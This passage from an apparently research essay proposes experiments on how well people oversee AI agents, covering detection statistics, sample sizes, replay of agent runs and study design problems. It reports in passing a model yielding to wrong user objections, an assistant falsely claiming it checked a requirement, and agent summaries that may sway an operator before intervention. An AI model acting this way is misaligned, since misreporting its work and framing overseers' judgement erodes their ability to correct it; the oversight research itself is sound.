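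Language models provide a real example of a shift in criterion alone. In *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026), users disputed GPT-6 Luna Pro's answers, sometimes rightly and sometimes wrongly. The model gave way to 5% of wrong objections and 56% of right ones when users appealed to authority, and to 21% and 83% when they simply persisted. Its d′ was 1.72 in both cases, but a test that used only wrong objections would have made the model look four times as gullible when users persisted.

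Collecting the missing data would take little extra work, since participants already answer many harmless requests. Some participants refuse none of them, and z is infinite for a rate of zero. The usual correction, which *Beyond Accuracy* applies, is to add 0.5 to both the number of hits and the number of false alarms, and 1 to the number of requests of each kind.

A shift in criterion can be reasonable. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) explains that the best criterion depends on how common the targets are and on the costs and benefits of each decision. If only errors have costs, an operator should refuse a command when the evidence favours danger by a factor of at least

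β = (chance of a safe command ÷ chance of a dangerous one) × (cost of a needless refusal ÷ cost of a missed danger)

In this model, the logarithm of β equals c × d′, so moving the criterion from 1.42 to 2.11 would be the right response for a tester who came to think danger about half as likely as before. That is a modest revision after 50 harmless requests. The dangerous commands she approves would do just as much harm, but her judgement would not have deteriorated.

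The best criterion also depends on what the system reports. According to *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023), a person with an automated aid should object more readily when the aid signals a problem than when it does not. Researchers should therefore calculate hits and false alarms separately for requests with and without warnings. Otherwise, a change in how often the agent gives warnings could look like a change in the operator.

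### How many participants

Suppose that each participant sees one dangerous command, half of them early in the session and half late. The number needed in each group is

n = [1.96√(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two catch rates and p is their average. The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of reporting a difference that doesn't exist, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of finding one that does. With rates of 17% and 5%, n is about 106, or 212 people in all. That is a fifth of the number Anthropic tested. Detecting a smaller fall, from 17% to 12%, would take nearly 780 people in each group.

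Showing that sensitivity has not changed is harder. If 106 people per group also judged 50 harmless commands each, the margin of error on the change in d′ would be about ±0.5 by a rough calculation, which is more than half of the starting value of 0.93. An experiment of this size could therefore show that detection fell without showing whether people had become less able to tell harmful commands from harmless ones or only less suspicious. Halving the margin would take about four times as many people.

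### The agent's summary or the raw record

Researchers could test whether an agent influences its operator before she can intervene by varying what people read before their first decision. In the forty-step migration, that decision comes at step 7, when the agent proposes to merge customer records that share an email address. One group of developers would first read the agent's summary, which describes "many duplicate customer records". Another would read the raw record of what the agent found. Both groups would then see the same plan and ten pairs of records it would merge, including some that plainly belong to different people. If the developers who read the summary approved the plan more often, the summary would have affected their judgement before they could intervene.

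The comparison needs a third group, because a raw record differs from the agent's summary in length and detail as well as in framing. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that people reviewing long records of an agent's actions felt overwhelmed and missed errors, so the group reading the raw record might do worse because of its length alone. The third group would read a summary as long as the agent's but written by someone else, stating only that some records share an email address. A difference in results between the two groups reading summaries would show the effect of the agent's framing.

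*Beyond Accuracy* reports an experiment of this kind with AI overseers instead of people. Five language models judged an assistant's restaurant recommendations, which either met all of a user's requirements or broke exactly one. The researchers kept the recommendation and the customer reviews the same and varied only the assistant's account of its work, from no account to a detailed one in which the assistant falsely claimed to have checked the broken requirement.

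The overseers caught at least 99% of the errors at every level of detail, but they rejected more of the correct recommendations when the accounts were more elaborate. In the most susceptible model, these false alarms rose from 58% to 96%. Labelling each review with the restaurant it described removed much of the effect. People may respond differently, but the result is a reason to record false alarms in this design too, since an agent's summary could make operators more or less suspicious. The review that revealed the error was always on display, so the experiment did not test accounts that hide the evidence.

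If developers made the same decision after each of the three texts, the agent's framing would not have influenced their first decision. It could still influence later ones, for example through a long series of harmless requests.

### Losing skill and missing faults

One participant in *Looks Fine to Me* said their coding skills were "getting rusty" because they generated everything with AI. A crossover experiment could test whether developers in this position also miss more of an agent's errors. Each developer would spend three months working with an agent and three months writing migrations by hand, in random order. At the end of each period, they would write a migration unaided and review several of the agent's migrations, some with deliberately planted errors.

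In a smaller study by Tang and colleagues, each participant did eight web tasks alone and eight while supervising an agent. The researchers did not tell them that the study concerned manipulative designs. Testing the same people in both roles keeps differences between people out of the comparison, but 16 tasks are far too few for anyone to lose a skill.

If developers wrote worse migrations after three months with the agent but caught as many faults as before, the lost skill would not have impaired their supervision. If they wrote equally good migrations but caught fewer faults, the cause would be something other than lost skill, perhaps reduced attention. If both declined, the result would fit the claim without proving it, because months of easy approvals could weaken skill and attention separately.

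A second random assignment would help to separate the possible explanations. Half of the developers could be assigned to spend an afternoon a week writing migrations by hand during their months with the agent. If practice preserved their skill and they caught more faults than the others, lost skill would probably explain why the others missed those faults. If practice preserved their skill but they caught no more faults, that explanation would fail. This would also test a remedy that Mitchell and colleagues recommend.

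A crossover trial is less reliable when effects last from one period into the next. A developer who loses skill during three months with the agent may not recover it in the next three, and one who starts by hand would still benefit from that practice when she switches to the agent. Both effects would make the difference between the two periods look too small. An employer could avoid this by randomly choosing which teams get the agent now and which get it a year later, then testing all of them before the second group starts. This design needs more people, but it would also provide the comparison group that the Polish colonoscopy study lacked.

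### Replaying the run

None of these experiments shows whether an objection would have prevented any harm. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, and counterfactual replay can measure this directly. In a replay, researchers restore the system to its state before a chosen step, change what happens there and let the agent continue.

In the migration, researchers could restore the shop's database to step 38, refuse the clean-up script and confirm that the old table survives. If they started from step 39, no decision could bring the table back. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, calls the last step at which a new decision can still rescue the run the "point of commitment", and finds it by letting the agent choose again at each step. Research on supervision would have to impose the operator's refusal instead, because an agent might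 make the same mistake every time it chose.

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, used replay to score AI models that supervised other AI agents. The agents worked in the simulated back office of an online shop, where they issued refunds, handled product recalls and corrected stock records. The supervisor saw each irreversible action before the agent took it and could replace one action in the whole run. The agent then continued from that point five times. Canale and Soulis also replayed the agent's original action five times and defined the supervisor's effect as

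effect = success rate after the replacement − success rate after the original action

The subtraction matters because agents sometimes recover by themselves. When Canale and Soulis restarted failed runs from random steps without changing anything, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded.

Five models each supervised 62 runs that were heading for failure and 25 that were heading for success. Each model intervened in at least 59 of the failing runs and in one to eight of the others. Counting every intervention as a catch would give a detection rate of at least 95%, but the interventions raised the agents' success rate on the failing runs by only 31 to 46 percentage points. Some interventions came before the agent had made its mistake, and others did not correct it.

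*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a similar gap between noticing a problem and solving it. One of the agent systems it examined often detected that it was stuck in a loop. It then changed its next action but kept the false belief that had caused the loop, so the loop came back in another form.

Canale and Soulis also gave four of the supervisors the complete record of each failed run and told them that it had failed. GPT-6.1 Sol's corrections then raised the success rate by 45 points, compared with 31 when it supervised the same runs live. The other three supervisors showed no clear difference. If some people show the same gap, a test in which developers review finished migrations could overestimate how well they would intervene during a migration.

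To apply the method to people, researchers would put developers in the supervisor's role, some new to the agent and some with months of experience, and replay each run with and without their interventions. In one comparison, they would need to keep the agent the same to see how months of use had changed what its operators contribute. In a second, they would need to pair the operators with the newest agent each month to see whether the shop's customers were better or worse off overall. The claim about the joint result would fail if harm, weighted by severity, kept falling.

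Replay works best when researchers can restore everything the agent touched. Canale and Soulis could do this because their shop was a deterministic simulation. Shah's method does not cover tools with real side effects, such as sending an email. When a run cannot be repeated, *CausalFlow* (2026) predicts how the rest of it would have gone, but this can introduce errors that a rerun would not.

### What makes these tests hard

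Dangerous requests are too rare to study unless researchers plant some. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, a developer who answers a hundred a day will see one about every two weeks. But people look harder for common targets, so planting one in every twenty requests would make participants more careful than they are at work. Planting only one per person is closer to ordinary work, but it requires hundreds of participants.

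Participants who know about the test may also behave differently. A developer who catches a fake command will expect more of them, so only the first reliably measures her usual care. Researchers can ask people to agree beforehand to unannounced tests and explain everything afterwards, but even asking may make them more alert. Experienced developers who could serve as an unexposed group are also hard to find. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

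The agent may change during a months-long study, even without an announced update. Researchers could freeze one version, but their findings might then apply only to an agent that nobody uses. Richard and colleagues recommend stating in advance when evidence about a system expires. Studies of the system's operators should also state when their evidence expires.

By the end of a year-long study of agents' approval prompts, far fewer people may be answering them. On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that automatic checks would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on three of its plans.

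Studies of real work also require detailed records of what each employee read, how long it took and what she approved. Employees who fear for their jobs may refuse more requests, which would change the criterion the researchers want to measure. Outside researchers could keep the individual records and give the employer only group averages. Employees would still have to trust that arrangement, and those who declined to take part might be the least careful reviewers.

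Planting errors in real work can also harm people who never agreed to it. A developer who believes a fake warning might take a working shop offline, and one who expects fakes might dismiss a real warning. In a hospital, a fake growth on a patient's scan could lead to an unnecessary procedure unless the software immediately revealed that the growth was fake, as airport screening software does with its planted images. Researchers can avoid these risks by using copies of past cases, but then participants have less at stake.

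Finally, researchers can make their results more credible by preregistering the study, which means publishing the hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that this matters especially when agents are the subjects of an experiment, because researchers can try many combinations of models, prompts and settings at almost no cost and report only the most striking. Experiments on supervision involve these choices as well as the usual ones about human participants, and researchers must also decide which faults to plant and when a session counts as late. A threshold such as Anthropic's 50 prompts is more convincing if the researchers chose it before they saw the data.

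At least one relevant project has begun. RC Trust's *What happens to human oversight when AI Acts more and more Independently?* announces that Sofiia Hutsal joined the German research centre on 1 November 2026 to study how fatigue, time pressure and excessive trust affect people's oversight of AI agents, as part of a doctorate at the University of Duisburg-Essen. The announcement describes no experiments and does not mention preregistration, so it is too early to tell which of the five claims her results could test.
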